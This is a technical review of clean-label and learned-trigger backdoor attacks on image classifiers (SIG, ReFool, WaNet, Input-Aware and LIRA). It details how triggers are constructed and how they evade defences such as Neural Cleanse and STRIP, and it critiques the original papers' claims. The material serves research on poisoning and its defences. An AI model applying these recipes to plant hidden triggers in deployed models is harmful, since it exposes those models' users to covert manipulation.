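Barni and colleagues say that attacks with correct labels need an order of magnitude more poisoned pictures, but their figures don't quite establish this. They compare their 20% or more with the 1–4% that an earlier dirty-label attack needed, but their percentages are shares of one class, and they don't say what the 1–4% is a share of. On MNIST, 20% of one digit is only about 2% of the whole training set. Turner and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare numbers of pictures on a single dataset.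 Their results suggest a larger gap, since 1,250 correctly labelled pictures usually did worse than 75 mislabelled ones.

The traffic signs were harder to attack. Barni and colleagues used the 16 largest classes of the German collection, with about 1,000 training pictures each, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They altered 20% of the target class, about 200 pictures, by adding six waves of strength 20. Across four wave strengths at test time, the success rate ranged from 73% to 83% for one speed-limit sign and from 26% to 78% for a danger sign.

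These averages cover only the seven classes, out of fifteen, on which the attack worked best. If it never worked on the other eight, the best figure for the speed-limit sign would fall from 83% to 39%, so the average over all fifteen lies between those figures. Signs that resembled the target were generally easier to attack, and other speed-limit signs were misclassified as "50" more often than other kinds of sign. Poisoning more of the target class didn't help much. Barni and colleagues claim only that the attack on traffic signs works "to some extent".

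They also planted two backdoors in one network by giving each target class a wave of a different frequency. At a test strength of 40, the two backdoors worked 80% and 56% of the time, again averaged over the seven best classes. The network had therefore learned to tell the two sets of stripes apart, not just to react to any disturbance in the image.

SIG performs poorly when the attacker can alter only a few images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate below 1% with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a maximum change of 10 intensity steps per pixel. A trigger from a different fixed formula reached 96% under the same limits.

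### ReFool: a reflection in a window

Stripes on a traffic sign have no innocent explanation if somebody notices them. Reflections do, because people often take photographs through glass. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, a different group from the Liu and colleagues who developed Fine-Pruning, built the ReFool attack on a standard model of how reflections form:

T(x) = x + r ⊗ k

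The picture r is the scene reflected in the glass, and can be any ordinary photograph. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of r with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, with weights given by the kernel k. ReFool uses three kernels to reproduce different physical situations.

In the first, the reflected scene and the scene behind the glass are both in focus, so the kernel is a single number that dims the reflection. In the second, the camera focuses on the scene behind the glass, so the reflection is blurred. In the third, light bounces off both the front and the back of thick glass, producing a reflection and a slightly displaced second copy, which photographers call a ghost.

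For example, a reflection might be a row of four pixels with values 100, 0, 200 and 0, dimmed to a fifth of its brightness. In the blurred version, each pixel keeps half of its own value and gains a quarter of each neighbour's, with pixels beyond the edges counted as zero. The ghost version adds a second copy of the row at half the strength, shifted one pixel to the right.

| Situation | Residual | Triggered image |
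|---|---|---|
| Reflection in focus | 20, 0, 40, 0 | 120, 100, 240, 200 |
| Reflection out of focus | 10, 15, 20, 10 | 110, 115, 220, 210 |
| Thick glass | 20, 10, 40, 20 | 120, 110, 240, 220 |

Blended also lays one picture over another, but it fades the original, so its residual depends on x. A reflection only adds light, so for a given r and k, the residual is the same on every picture apart from clipping, as with SIG. But ReFool varies r and k. For each poisoned picture, Liu and colleagues randomly chose a reflection from a set of 200 and one of the three situations, then drew that situation's settings from a range. An in-focus reflection, for example, had between 5% and 40% of its original brightness, so a white object in it could add 13 to 102 steps.

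### Choosing the reflections

Not every photograph makes a good trigger. A small reflection may be too slight for the network to learn, and a very bright one is conspicuous. Liu and colleagues started with 5,000 candidates from PascalVOC, a public collection of photographs, gave them all the same score, and repeated four steps:

1. Take the 200 candidates with the highest scores. In the first round all the scores are equal, so the choice is random.
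2. Add each of the 200 to one training picture of the target class.
3. Train a network on the resulting dataset.
4. Add each of the 200 to a set of clean pictures from the other classes, and count how many the network assigns to the target class. This count is the reflection's new score.

At the end of each round, every candidate outside the 200 gets the median score. Reflections that scored below the median therefore rank behind untested ones, and new candidates enter the next round. Liu and colleagues report that the procedure found effective reflections within nine rounds.

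The network in step 3 is a surrogate, which the attacker discards afterwards. Liu and colleagues ran the selection once, with a ResNet-34 and German traffic signs, then used the same 200 reflections to attack classifiers of Belgian and Chinese traffic signs, faces and everyday objects. An attacker can therefore choose the reflections before seeing the victim's data, but still needs access to that data to poison it.

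The score counts only successful misclassifications, so any subtlety in the reflections has to come from the limits on the kernel's settings.

### What ReFool achieved

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class in each dataset. They compared ReFool with SIG at a wave strength of 20 and with the attack by Turner and colleagues.

| Dataset | Share of all training pictures poisoned | SIG | Turner and colleagues' attack | ReFool | Clean accuracy, honest network → ReFool |
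|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 3.16% | 73.3% | 78.0% | 91.7% | 87.4% → 86.3% |
| Belgian signs | 2.31% | 51.9% | 46.3% | 85.7% | 99.9% → 99.5% |
| Chinese signs | 0.91% | 57.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 97.1% → 95.0% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.57% | 69.0% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 91.3% → 91.1% |
| Twelve ImageNet classes | 3.27% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 82.1% | 91.8% → 90.3% |

Liu and colleagues also tested the BadNets patch, which succeeded only 11% to 43% of the time. They say they used the default settings from the BadNets paper, but in that paper Gu and colleagues mislabeled the poisoned images and reported far higher success, so the low figures are little evidence of how well the original attack works.

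The Chinese signs are the most informative case. The training set had 2,028 pictures, so a poisoning rate of 0.91% means about 18 poisoned ones, with at most 18 different reflections. At test time, Liu and colleagues drew from all 200 reflections, and the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time. Most of these must have been new to the network, so it had apparently learned something reflections share, perhaps the added light or the faint second outline.

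That helps the attacker, who doesn't have to reproduce a particular picture, but it could also expose the attack. A network that responds to reflections in general might misclassify ordinary photographs taken through a window, and users would see errors that no attacker had triggered. The experiments measured success with the 200 chosen reflections, so they don't show how often an everyday reflection would set off the backdoor.

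The three kinds of reflection worked about equally well on the German signs. In-focus reflections succeeded 87.3% of the time, blurred ones 90.5%, double ones 90.3% and a random mixture 91.7%. The success rate rose as more of the class was poisoned, then levelled off at 40%.

In the main comparison, where the target was always the first class in the dataset, clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Liu and colleagues say this was true in all their tests, but their results for other target classes on the German traffic signs contradict that. The attack succeeded 88% to 92% of the time on those classes, but for two of them clean accuracy was about 81–82%, roughly 6 points below the 87.4% of a network trained without the backdoor. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice that drop.

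ReFool's success depends heavily on how strong the reflection is. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), ReFool succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 with its own settings and 1% of the training set poisoned, but only 54% of the time when no pixel could change by more than 16 intensity levels. Many of ReFool's reflections go well beyond that limit, so it succeeds partly by making large changes that look natural.

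ReFool alters pictures less than SIG does by average squared change per pixel, which Liu and colleagues report as 75 for ReFool and 202 for SIG on the Chinese signs. The SIG figure is close to the 200 expected when Δ is 20, since a wave of strength Δ has an average square of Δ²/2. These averages don't measure how noticeable the changes are to a person. SIG spreads its change evenly across the picture, whereas a reflection concentrates it where the reflected scene is bright.

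*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections to make a model that answers questions about road scenes give needlessly long, slow answers. With a bicycle as the reflection, the attack worked 2.87% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, but 70.92% of the time at 20%. Researchers still test new detectors against both SIG and ReFool, for example in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025).

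### Is ReFool's trigger fixed?

In SIG, the attacker fixes the trigger's formula, strength and frequency, so every poisoned picture gets the same residual. In ReFool, only the formula is fixed. The residual changes from one poisoned picture to the next because the reflection and the kernel change.

The trigger is still not sample-specific, because the image does not determine which reflection it gets. ReFool's trigger function is best thought of as a family of simple functions, from which the attacker draws one at random each time. The same photograph could get a different reflection on a second draw, and two unrelated photographs could get the same one.

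The variety makes the trigger harder to remove. Liu and colleagues considered a defender who knows what kind of trigger the attacker used, removes it from the poisoned training pictures and retrains the network. Subtracting SIG's wave cut the attack's success rate on the German signs from 73% to 17%. Running a reflection-removal program against ReFool cut its success rate only from 92% to 85% on the signs, but from 82% to 37% on the ImageNet pictures.

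However, the defender facing SIG had the exact signal, while the one facing ReFool knew only that there was a reflection somewhere. With the reflection and kernel for a particular picture, a defender could subtract the reflection just as easily, except where clipping had destroyed information. ReFool is protected because learning the residual for one picture doesn't give the defender the residual for the next.

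The selection step makes it harder to call the trigger predefined. In Li and colleagues' formula, a trigger is predefined if the set of permitted triggers has one member, but here the attacker searches 5,000 photographs by training networks and keeping the photographs that work. This is a coarse form of optimisation against a model, because it selects photographs without changing their pixels. The trigger is most accurately described as a predefined formula with a learned shortlist of photographs. Surveys have had to choose a single label, and *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts the trigger as partly optimised, while *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls it "dynamic".

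An attacker could also skip the selection and use 200 photographs picked at random, as in the first round. The trigger would then be fully predefined and would still vary from picture to picture, though some of the reflections would probably be too small for the network to learn.

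## WaNet: a predefined image warp with an altered training scheme

WaNet, short for "warping-based poisoned networks", uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, as if the picture were printed on rubber and pulled gently in several directions. The warp only moves what is already in the image, whereas Patched, Blended, SIG and ReFool add a sticker, a second image, stripes and a reflection, respectively. Nguyen and Tran reasoned that people are bad at noticing small changes of shape while networks are good at it. In their own test, viewers missed far more warped images than images from the other four attacks.

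The attacker draws the warp at random before training and never adjusts it to a model, so the trigger function is predefined. Nguyen and Tran alter the training by adding a third kind of example to the usual clean and poisoned ones. They assume that the attacker runs the training, but later experiments suggest that the attack needs less access.

### Making the warp

WaNet's trigger function is

T(x) = W(x, M).

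M is the warping field. For each pixel of the new picture, it gives a horizontal and a vertical offset, which together locate a point in the old picture. W is the resampling step, which sets the new pixel's brightness to the brightness at that point. When the point falls between pixels, as it usually does, W takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones.

The attacker builds M in five steps:

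1. Place a grid of k by k control points evenly over the picture, and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one per direction.
2. Divide all the numbers by their average size, ignoring signs.
3. Multiply them by the strength s.
4. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the picture by fitting a smooth surface through the control points, so that every pixel gets an offset.
5. Shorten any offset that would point outside the picture.

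Suppose four of the random numbers are 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2. Their average size is 0.2, so step 2 turns them into 0.5, −1.5, 1 and −1. With s = 0.5, step 3 gives 0.25, −0.75, 0.5 and −0.5. The average size is now s, whether the original draws were large or small. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5 in their main experiments. By their formula, the average offset at a control point is half a pixel in each direction, and the trigger comes from 32 random numbers.

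The last two steps make the result look natural. Enlarging a coarse grid makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the picture bends without breaking up. The clipping in step 5 prevents plain or black strips along the edges.

Nguyen and Tran chose an uneven warp that a change of camera viewpoint doesn't create. Tilting or shifting the whole picture would be easier, but a clean photograph taken from a slightly different viewpoint could then be identical to a triggered one. ReFool runs a similar risk with real reflections.

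The WaNet paper describes the warp as almost invisible when the grid size k is below 6 and the strength s is below 0.75. Very small values don't work well because the triggered images then look nearly the same as clean ones. Since only 10% of the training images carry the trigger, the network then treats their labels much like ordinary labelling mistakes. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose with both settings, then levelled off near 100%. Whatever the settings, the warping field M is drawn once and used for every training image and every later attack.

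### One function, opposite residuals

On the four-pixel row, the simplest warp samples every pixel from half a pixel to its right. Each of the first three new pixels is therefore the average of the old pixel in that position and the next one. The last pixel's sampling point would fall past the edge, so it is clipped back to the last pixel, whose value stays the same. A real field varies from place to place, since an equal shift everywhere would only displace the picture.

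| | Dark to light | Light to dark | No edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean row x | 100, 100, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Warped row T(x) | 100, 150, 200, 200 | 200, 150, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Residual T(x) − x | 0, 50, 0, 0 | 0, −50, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The same function raises the second pixel by 50 in one row, lowers it by 50 in another and leaves a flat row alone. If a pixel looks a distance d to the right, with d between 0 and 1, its residual is

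d × (the next pixel − this pixel).

The attacker's field determines the distance d, but the difference between the pixels depends on the picture. The warp therefore changes pixels at edges and in textured areas and has no effect in a clear sky.

Blended's residual also depends on the picture, but it contains a fixed pattern that anyone with the clean image can extract. Someone with a clean and a warped copy of one photograph can recover much less about WaNet's field. In the dark-to-light row, dividing 50 by 100 gives the offset at the second pixel, 0.5, but the offsets at the other three pixels can't be recovered because there was no edge next to them. Wu and colleagues list WaNet as both "sample-specific" and "static", which makes sense if "sample-specific" describes the pixel changes and "static" describes the field.

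The warp is also harder to detect with a single filter. The filter that detected Blended's pattern, which adds pixels 1 and 3 and subtracts pixels 2 and 4, gives −50, 50 and 0 for the three warped rows. Over many photographs, such values would largely cancel out, so the network has to combine several filters to find a feature that warped pictures share.

One candidate is the blur from averaging neighbouring pixels, which is strongest where the offset is near half a pixel and almost absent where it is near zero. Since the field never changes, the blurred and sharp areas are in the same places in every triggered image. A network could learn to recognise this faint pattern without learning anything about shape.

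Nguyen and Tran found that networks they trained in the usual way on clean and warped pictures had high clean accuracy and high attack success, but seemed to have learned what they call pixel-wise artifacts instead of the warp. They don't identify the artifacts, so blur is only a plausible guess. They also show that Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that sends every picture to one class, detected the backdoors in these networks.

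### Noise mode

Their remedy, noise mode, is to show the network pictures with a different warp and the correct label. To make such a picture, they add a fresh random offset R to the field at every pixel and resample the picture with M + R. Each training example (x, y) then takes one of three forms:

- (x, y), with probability 1 − ρₐ − ρₙ
- (W(x, M), η(y)), with probability ρₐ
- (W(x, M + R), y), with probability ρₙ

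Nguyen and Tran set the attack probability ρₐ to 0.1 and the noise probability ρₙ to 0.2. In one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 35,000 are clean, 5,000 carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and 10,000 carry a noisy warp and keep their original labels.

On the four-pixel row, the trigger's offsets were all 0.5. If the random additions are 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, the offsets become 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. The row 100, 100, 200, 200 then becomes 100, 110, 200, 200. The network has to give the correct class for this row and the attacker's class for 100, 150, 200, 200, which the unaltered trigger produces.

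A network that relied on traces of resampling would now do badly in training. Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the network predicts it whenever it detects such traces. It would match the labels of all 5,000 triggered pictures but be wrong on about 9,000 of the 10,000 noisy ones, since only a tenth of them show airplanes. To reduce the loss on both groups, it has to respond to the particular field M.

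For a clean CIFAR-10 network, the patch Neural Cleanse needed to make the network classify every picture as an airplane was large and roughly shaped like an airplane. For a WaNet network trained without noise mode, a few scattered points were enough, and the patch's small size exposed the backdoor. With noise mode, the patch was again large and resembled the clean network's. The results were the same on MNIST and German traffic signs, and for a second target class.

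Noise mode warps each picture by M plus random jitter, although Nguyen and Tran introduce it as training on random warps that differ from M. The jitter is independent at every pixel, so the noisy warp is rough, while M is smooth. Nguyen and Tran call the jitter Gaussian noise, but their formula draws it uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes it about as large on average as the warp itself. Noise mode teaches a narrower distinction than its description suggests, because the network could pass this training by telling smooth warps from rough ones. If the noise tests used the same formula, they can't show whether another smooth warp, such as the distortion from a cheap lens, would also trigger the backdoor.

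### What the trained networks did

Nguyen and Tran trained all-to-one backdoors on four datasets. For the fourth, CelebA, they sorted celebrity faces into eight classes by whether the person was smiling, had a slightly open mouth and wore heavy makeup. Noise accuracy is the share of noisily warped pictures that the network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Noise accuracy |
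|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| German traffic signs | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy warp lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while the trigger warp redirected nearly every picture to the target class. The two warps differ by offsets of around half a pixel, so the network had learned to distinguish very similar distortions.

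Because the warping field is drawn at random, some draws might work much better than others. To test this, Nguyen and Tran drew eight fields and trained a CIFAR-10 network with each. Attack success averaged 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and clean accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. An attacker can apparently use any randomly drawn field, probably because step 2 gives every field the same average strength and the network learns the field during training.

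The all-to-all version succeeded 93.36% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 78.58% on CelebA, which Nguyen and Tran describe as a slight decrease. An all-to-all backdoor depends on recognising the true class, and the same CelebA network classified only 78.73% of clean faces correctly. The classifier's ordinary mistakes, rather than the trigger, therefore account for nearly all the failures on CelebA.

They also tested the attack through a camera by showing 50 clean and 50 triggered pictures on a screen, photographing the screen with a phone and giving the photographs to the network. It classified 49 of the clean pictures correctly (98%) and assigned 48 of the triggered ones to the target class (96%). The trigger, a distortion of about half a pixel, thus remained effective after the pictures were displayed, photographed and resampled a second time.

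Nguyen and Tran present this as evidence of a practical physical threat, but the test supports a narrower claim because they warped the pictures on a computer before displaying them. An attacker could do the same against a system that photographs screens or printouts, but nobody can bend a real car or stop sign according to a smooth random field. Earlier attacks used triggers that a person could carry into the scene, such as a Post-it note or sunglasses.

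### The original defence tests

Neural Cleanse gave the WaNet networks scores below its cut-off of 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they scored even lower than clean networks. Part of the reason is that Neural Cleanse searches for a single patch, and no single patch can reproduce the warp on all three rows. Overwriting the second pixel with 150 would match the warp exactly on the dark-to-light and light-to-dark rows, but on the flat row the warp leaves that pixel at 100. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *UNICORN* that most methods for reconstructing triggers look for one small, constant pattern in the pixels, whereas WaNet's pixel changes vary from picture to picture.

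This can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse detected the networks trained without noise mode, which had the same warp as their trigger. A defender can detect a backdoor without recovering the true trigger if the network also responds to a cruder one. Noise mode stops the network from responding to these cruder triggers.

A patch usually survives when STRIP blends the picture with others, but a warp depends on the edges in the picture. Mixing the dark-to-light row half and half with another picture would cut its residual from 50 to 25 and add unwarped edges from the other picture. The backdoor then stops working, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean picture. In Nguyen and Tran's tests, triggered and clean pictures had similar ranges of entropy scores.

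When Nguyen and Tran applied Fine-Pruning, clean accuracy was never much higher than attack success, no matter how many neurons they deleted, so removing the backdoor would also have ruined the classifier. The warp, like a blended pattern, covers the whole picture, and heat maps of the regions behind each prediction resembled those of a clean network, so they didn't reveal the backdoor.

Nguyen and Tran also tested spectral signatures, although this defence inspects training data and so falls outside their scenario. It records the network's internal activity for each picture, finds the direction in which that activity varies most, and checks whether some pictures form a separate group along that direction. In a test with 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, the clean and triggered pictures overlapped completely.

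That result shows only that one direction fails to separate the pictures. In a 2025 review of defence evaluations, Abad and colleagues class WaNet as stealthy in the pictures but not in the network's internal features. Nguyen and Tran's claim that no existing defence could recognise or mitigate their backdoor also soon became outdated. The unlearning method in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) cut the attack success of Nguyen and Tran's published CIFAR-10 model from 99.62% to 10.80%. The two detectors in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reached 96% and 98% accuracy on WaNet at a poisoning rate of 10%.

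### Does WaNet need control of training?

WaNet's three forms of training example are all labeled images, and noise mode doesn't change the loss, the network or the way the weights are updated. Someone who only supplies data could therefore warp and relabel some images and apply noisy warps to others. Wu and colleagues nevertheless follow Nguyen and Tran's assumption and classify WaNet as an attack that needs control of training.

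Whoever runs the training can reassign each photograph's form on every pass, so the same photograph may be clean in one pass, triggered in another and noisy in a third. A supplier has to choose each picture's form once, before delivery. The supplier also can't prevent the victim from cropping or flipping the pictures during training, which moves or mirrors the warp.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, noticed that WaNet changes only the training data and adapted its published code into a data-only attack. On CIFAR-10, they kept the original grid size, strength and noise rate but lowered the poisoning rate to 5%. They trained a ResNet-18, which is closely related to the network Nguyen and Tran had used, and applied random crops and flips after adding the trigger.

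| CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran, attacker runs the training | 10% | 94.15% | 99.55% |
| Huang and colleagues, attacker supplies data | 5% | 94.29% | 98.64% |

The data-only attack's success rate fell by less than one percentage point with half as many triggered pictures. The attack also still resisted Neural Cleanse. When Huang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger and then retrained the network to ignore it, the attack's success rate stayed at 98.52%, while the same treatment reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 2.33%. On a set of 9,051 photographs of 30 people's faces, the data-only WaNet succeeded 98.75% of the time.

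WaNet's results are somewhat weaker on a smaller network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 92.27% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Clean accuracy was 89.71%, compared with 91.19% for a network trained on clean data. The network and the training settings both differ from Nguyen and Tran's, so the lower figures can't be attributed to the attacker's loss of control.

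The attack does become easier to detect, since a reviewer can now find the wrong labels. The supplier must also alter more data than the poisoning rate indicates. At a noise rate of 0.2, the 5% attack involves about 2,500 triggered and 10,000 noisy pictures, together a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set. The noisy pictures have correct labels, so a label check wouldn't find them, but few suppliers contribute a quarter of a victim's data.

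A victim who runs the training can also defend against the backdoor by changing the training procedure. Huang and colleagues first trained most of the network without labels, so that it could not link the warp to a class, and only later used the labels that looked most reliable. This cut WaNet's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.64% to 0.39% and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points.

### Larger pictures

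The same data-only experiments exposed a weakness in WaNet that has little to do with the attacker's access. Huang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on 38,939 ImageNet photographs, each 224 pixels wide, in 30 classes. WaNet's original settings failed on these images. Even with the warp strength doubled to 1 and no noise mode, a 4-by-4 grid gave an attack success rate of only 6.87%.

| Control grid (strength 1, no noise mode) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
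|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 78.31% | 6.87% |
| 32 × 32 | 77.64% | 14.98% |
| 128 × 128 | 81.29% | 91.69% |
| 224 × 224 | 80.98% | 96.22% |

Nguyen and Tran tested only images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller. On a CIFAR-10 image, the control points of a 4-by-4 grid are about 10 pixels apart, so an offset of half a pixel bends the image noticeably over a short distance. When the image is 224 pixels wide, the points are about 75 pixels apart, and an offset of one pixel builds up so gradually that each small region is merely shifted. Such small shifts are common in ordinary photographs.

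The grid that worked best has one control point per pixel, so it doesn't need to be enlarged. Each pixel gets its own random offset, and the warp loses the smooth bending that made WaNet's images look natural. This setting is also far outside the range in which Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible.

Noise mode also worked poorly, reducing the attack success of the 224 × 224 version from 96.22% to 31.72%. This fits the suspicion that noise mode teaches networks to tell smooth warps from rough ones. When the trigger already moves every pixel by a separate random offset, adding noise produces a similarly rough warp, so the network gets contradictory labels for images it can hardly tell apart.

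Huang and colleagues therefore left noise mode out of their ImageNet attack. The original ablation suggests that Neural Cleanse should expose a backdoor trained this way, but the treatment based on Neural Cleanse left attack success at 99.32%. The treatment was generally weak on these larger images, where even a BadNets patch still worked 32.22% of the time. But it removed most of the patch's effect and none of the warp's, so noise mode can't be the only thing that protects a warp from a search for patches.

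## LIRA: a trigger function learned together with the classifier

The warp in WaNet stays fixed throughout training, so only the classifier adapts. An attacker who runs the training can let the trigger adapt as well. LIRA ("learnable, imperceptible and robust backdoor attack") does this by training the classifier together with a generator, a second network that takes an image and returns faint noise to add to it. The noise is different for every image, and in the main experiments it changed no pixel by more than about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255.

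### A separate trigger for every image

Before LIRA, and a few months before they published WaNet, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a trigger generator alongside a classifier in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. To get past defences that assume a single trigger, they wanted each image to have its own trigger, which would fail on any other image.

Each trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern p, which the attacker applies by masked replacement. Two small generator networks compute m and p from the input image x, whereas BadNets uses constants. Nguyen and Tran train the mask generator first and freeze it, then train the pattern generator and the classifier together.

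A generator may settle on the same pattern for every image, since one pattern is enough to plant a backdoor. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, which compares two images x and x′ with their patterns g(x) and g(x′):

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The four-pixel rows (100, 100, 200, 200) and (200, 200, 100, 100) are 200 apart. If their patterns are 400 apart, the loss is 0.5. If the patterns are 20 apart, the loss is 10, and it grows without limit as the patterns become identical.

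A trigger made for one image could still work on another, so the training includes what Nguyen and Tran call a cross-trigger mode. About 10% of the training images carry their own trigger and the attacker's label. Another 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep the correct label. The rest are clean. The classifier therefore has to learn whether a pattern matches the image instead of reacting to every odd-looking pattern. WaNet's noise mode applies much the same idea to warps.

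| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| German traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The generator made these triggers for test images, so they were new to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a mismatched trigger lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points, so the link between trigger and image was strong but imperfect.

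Nguyen and Tran also trained CIFAR-10 networks with parts of the method removed. Without the cross-trigger mode, the attack worked as well as before, but accuracy on mismatched triggers fell to around 10% because a trigger for one image now worked on the others. This network scored 9.43 on Neural Cleanse, far above the cut-off of 2 for flagging a backdoor. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then got contradictory labels for the same picture, and its accuracy stuck at 10%, chance level for ten classes. Removing both parts produced an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor. Using a generator is therefore not enough to hide a trigger from Neural Cleanse, and in this attack the classifier also had to learn to ignore mismatched triggers.

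People can easily see these triggers. Nguyen and Tran call their own patterns unnatural. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compares them to BadNets patches but describes LIRA's triggers as barely perceptible.

### LIRA's claim to be first

Doan and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, LIRA is the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier. The claim is wrong as stated, because *Input-aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* had already learned both. VinAI, the company where Nguyen and Tran worked, lists it as a NeurIPS conference paper from November 2020. LIRA appeared at the ICCV conference in 2021 and cites WaNet but not the earlier attack.

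Nguyen and Tran updated their pattern generator and the classifier together at every step. They froze the mask generator, so only part of their trigger function trained with the classifier. One could defend the claim on that basis, but the pattern carries most of the information. Wu and colleagues name both this attack and LIRA as examples in which the attacker can learn the trigger and the model's weights jointly.

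Doan and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, that LIRA is the first attack based on adding a perturbation to combine high attack success, normal clean accuracy and a trigger that people can't see. This is consistent with the Input-Aware attack, whose triggers are visible. The new parts of LIRA are a strict limit on how far any pixel can change and a formula that ties the trigger to the classifier.

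### The problem LIRA sets out to solve

LIRA looks for classifier weights θ that

minimise  Σ [ α L(f(x), y) + β L(f(T\*(x)), η(y)) ],

where T\* is the trigger function with the smallest total backdoor loss, Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y)), for that particular classifier, out of all the functions that change no pixel by more than ε.

As in ordinary poisoning, the sum consists of a loss on clean images and a loss on triggered ones. In LIRA, however, T\* depends on the classifier. The best trigger may change whenever the weights do, so one minimisation is nested inside another.

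α and β weight the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Doan and colleagues found that a larger α made clean accuracy converge sooner and a larger β did the same for the backdoor, but the final results didn't change. They set both to 0.5. Every training image appears both clean, with its correct label, and triggered, with the attacker's label, so the classifier sees as many triggered images as clean ones. The usual poisoning rate has little meaning here because the attacker doesn't need to hide the data.

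The trigger function is

T(x) = x + g(x),  with no value of g(x) above ε or below −ε.

In LIRA, the generator g is a neural network that computes the noise from each image, whereas SIG adds the same wave to every image. Doan and colleagues tried two designs for g, a simple autoencoder and the more complex U-Net. Both condense an image into a smaller summary and expand it into an output of the original size. The choice of design made little difference.

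The chosen limit of ε = 0.005, for pixel values from 0 to 1, equals about 1.3 brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale (0.005 × 255). The table shows what a generator might do with two rows of four pixels. The noise values are invented because a real generator's output depends on many thousands of weights.

| | Dark to light | Light to dark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean row x | 100, 100, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 100, 100 |
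| Noise g(x) | 1.2, −0.9, 0.3, −1.1 | −0.4, 1.0, −1.2, 0.7 |
| Triggered row T(x) | 101.2, 99.1, 200.3, 198.9 | 199.6, 201.0, 98.8, 100.7 |

The noise is also the residual, the difference between the triggered image and the clean one. Anyone who has a clean image and its triggered copy can work out Blended's pattern and apply it to other images, but with LIRA the same comparison gives the noise for that image only. The attacker's secret is the generator, which the attacker has to keep and run on every new image.

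### Why the training has two stages

One way to solve such a nested problem is to alternate between single updates of the classifier and the generator. Doan and colleagues argue that this rapid alternation can converge slowly or get stuck on a poor solution. Each generator update gives the classifier harder triggered images to learn. The classifier adjusts its decision boundary to fit them, which can reduce its accuracy on clean images. The backdoor loss can also drop to zero so quickly that the classifier makes little further progress on clean images.

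The LIRA paper compares this joint training to training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. The comparison is loose because the two networks in a GAN have opposite objectives, whereas LIRA's generator and classifier both get a lower loss when the classifier assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class. Their objectives conflict over clean images, which count only in the classifier's loss.

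LIRA deals with the instability by changing the trigger less often. It keeps two copies of the generator. An old copy makes the triggered images that the classifier trains on, while a new copy goes on learning. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It works out where the classifier's weights would move if the classifier trained on noise from the new copy.
2. It adjusts the new copy so that its noise works better on a classifier with those weights.
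3. It trains the actual classifier on the batch, once in clean form and once with noise from the old copy.

After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), the new copy replaces the old one, so the classifier has a whole epoch to learn each version of the trigger.

This was enough for MNIST, where a network trained without a backdoor reaches its best accuracy in two or three epochs. On the other datasets, such training takes several hundred epochs, and the backdoored classifier never reached normal clean accuracy while the trigger kept changing. Doan and colleagues therefore stop the first stage after 50 epochs, then freeze the generator and train only the classifier in the second stage. The whole run lasts 1,000 epochs, according to *Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021), so the trigger changes only during the first 5% of training.

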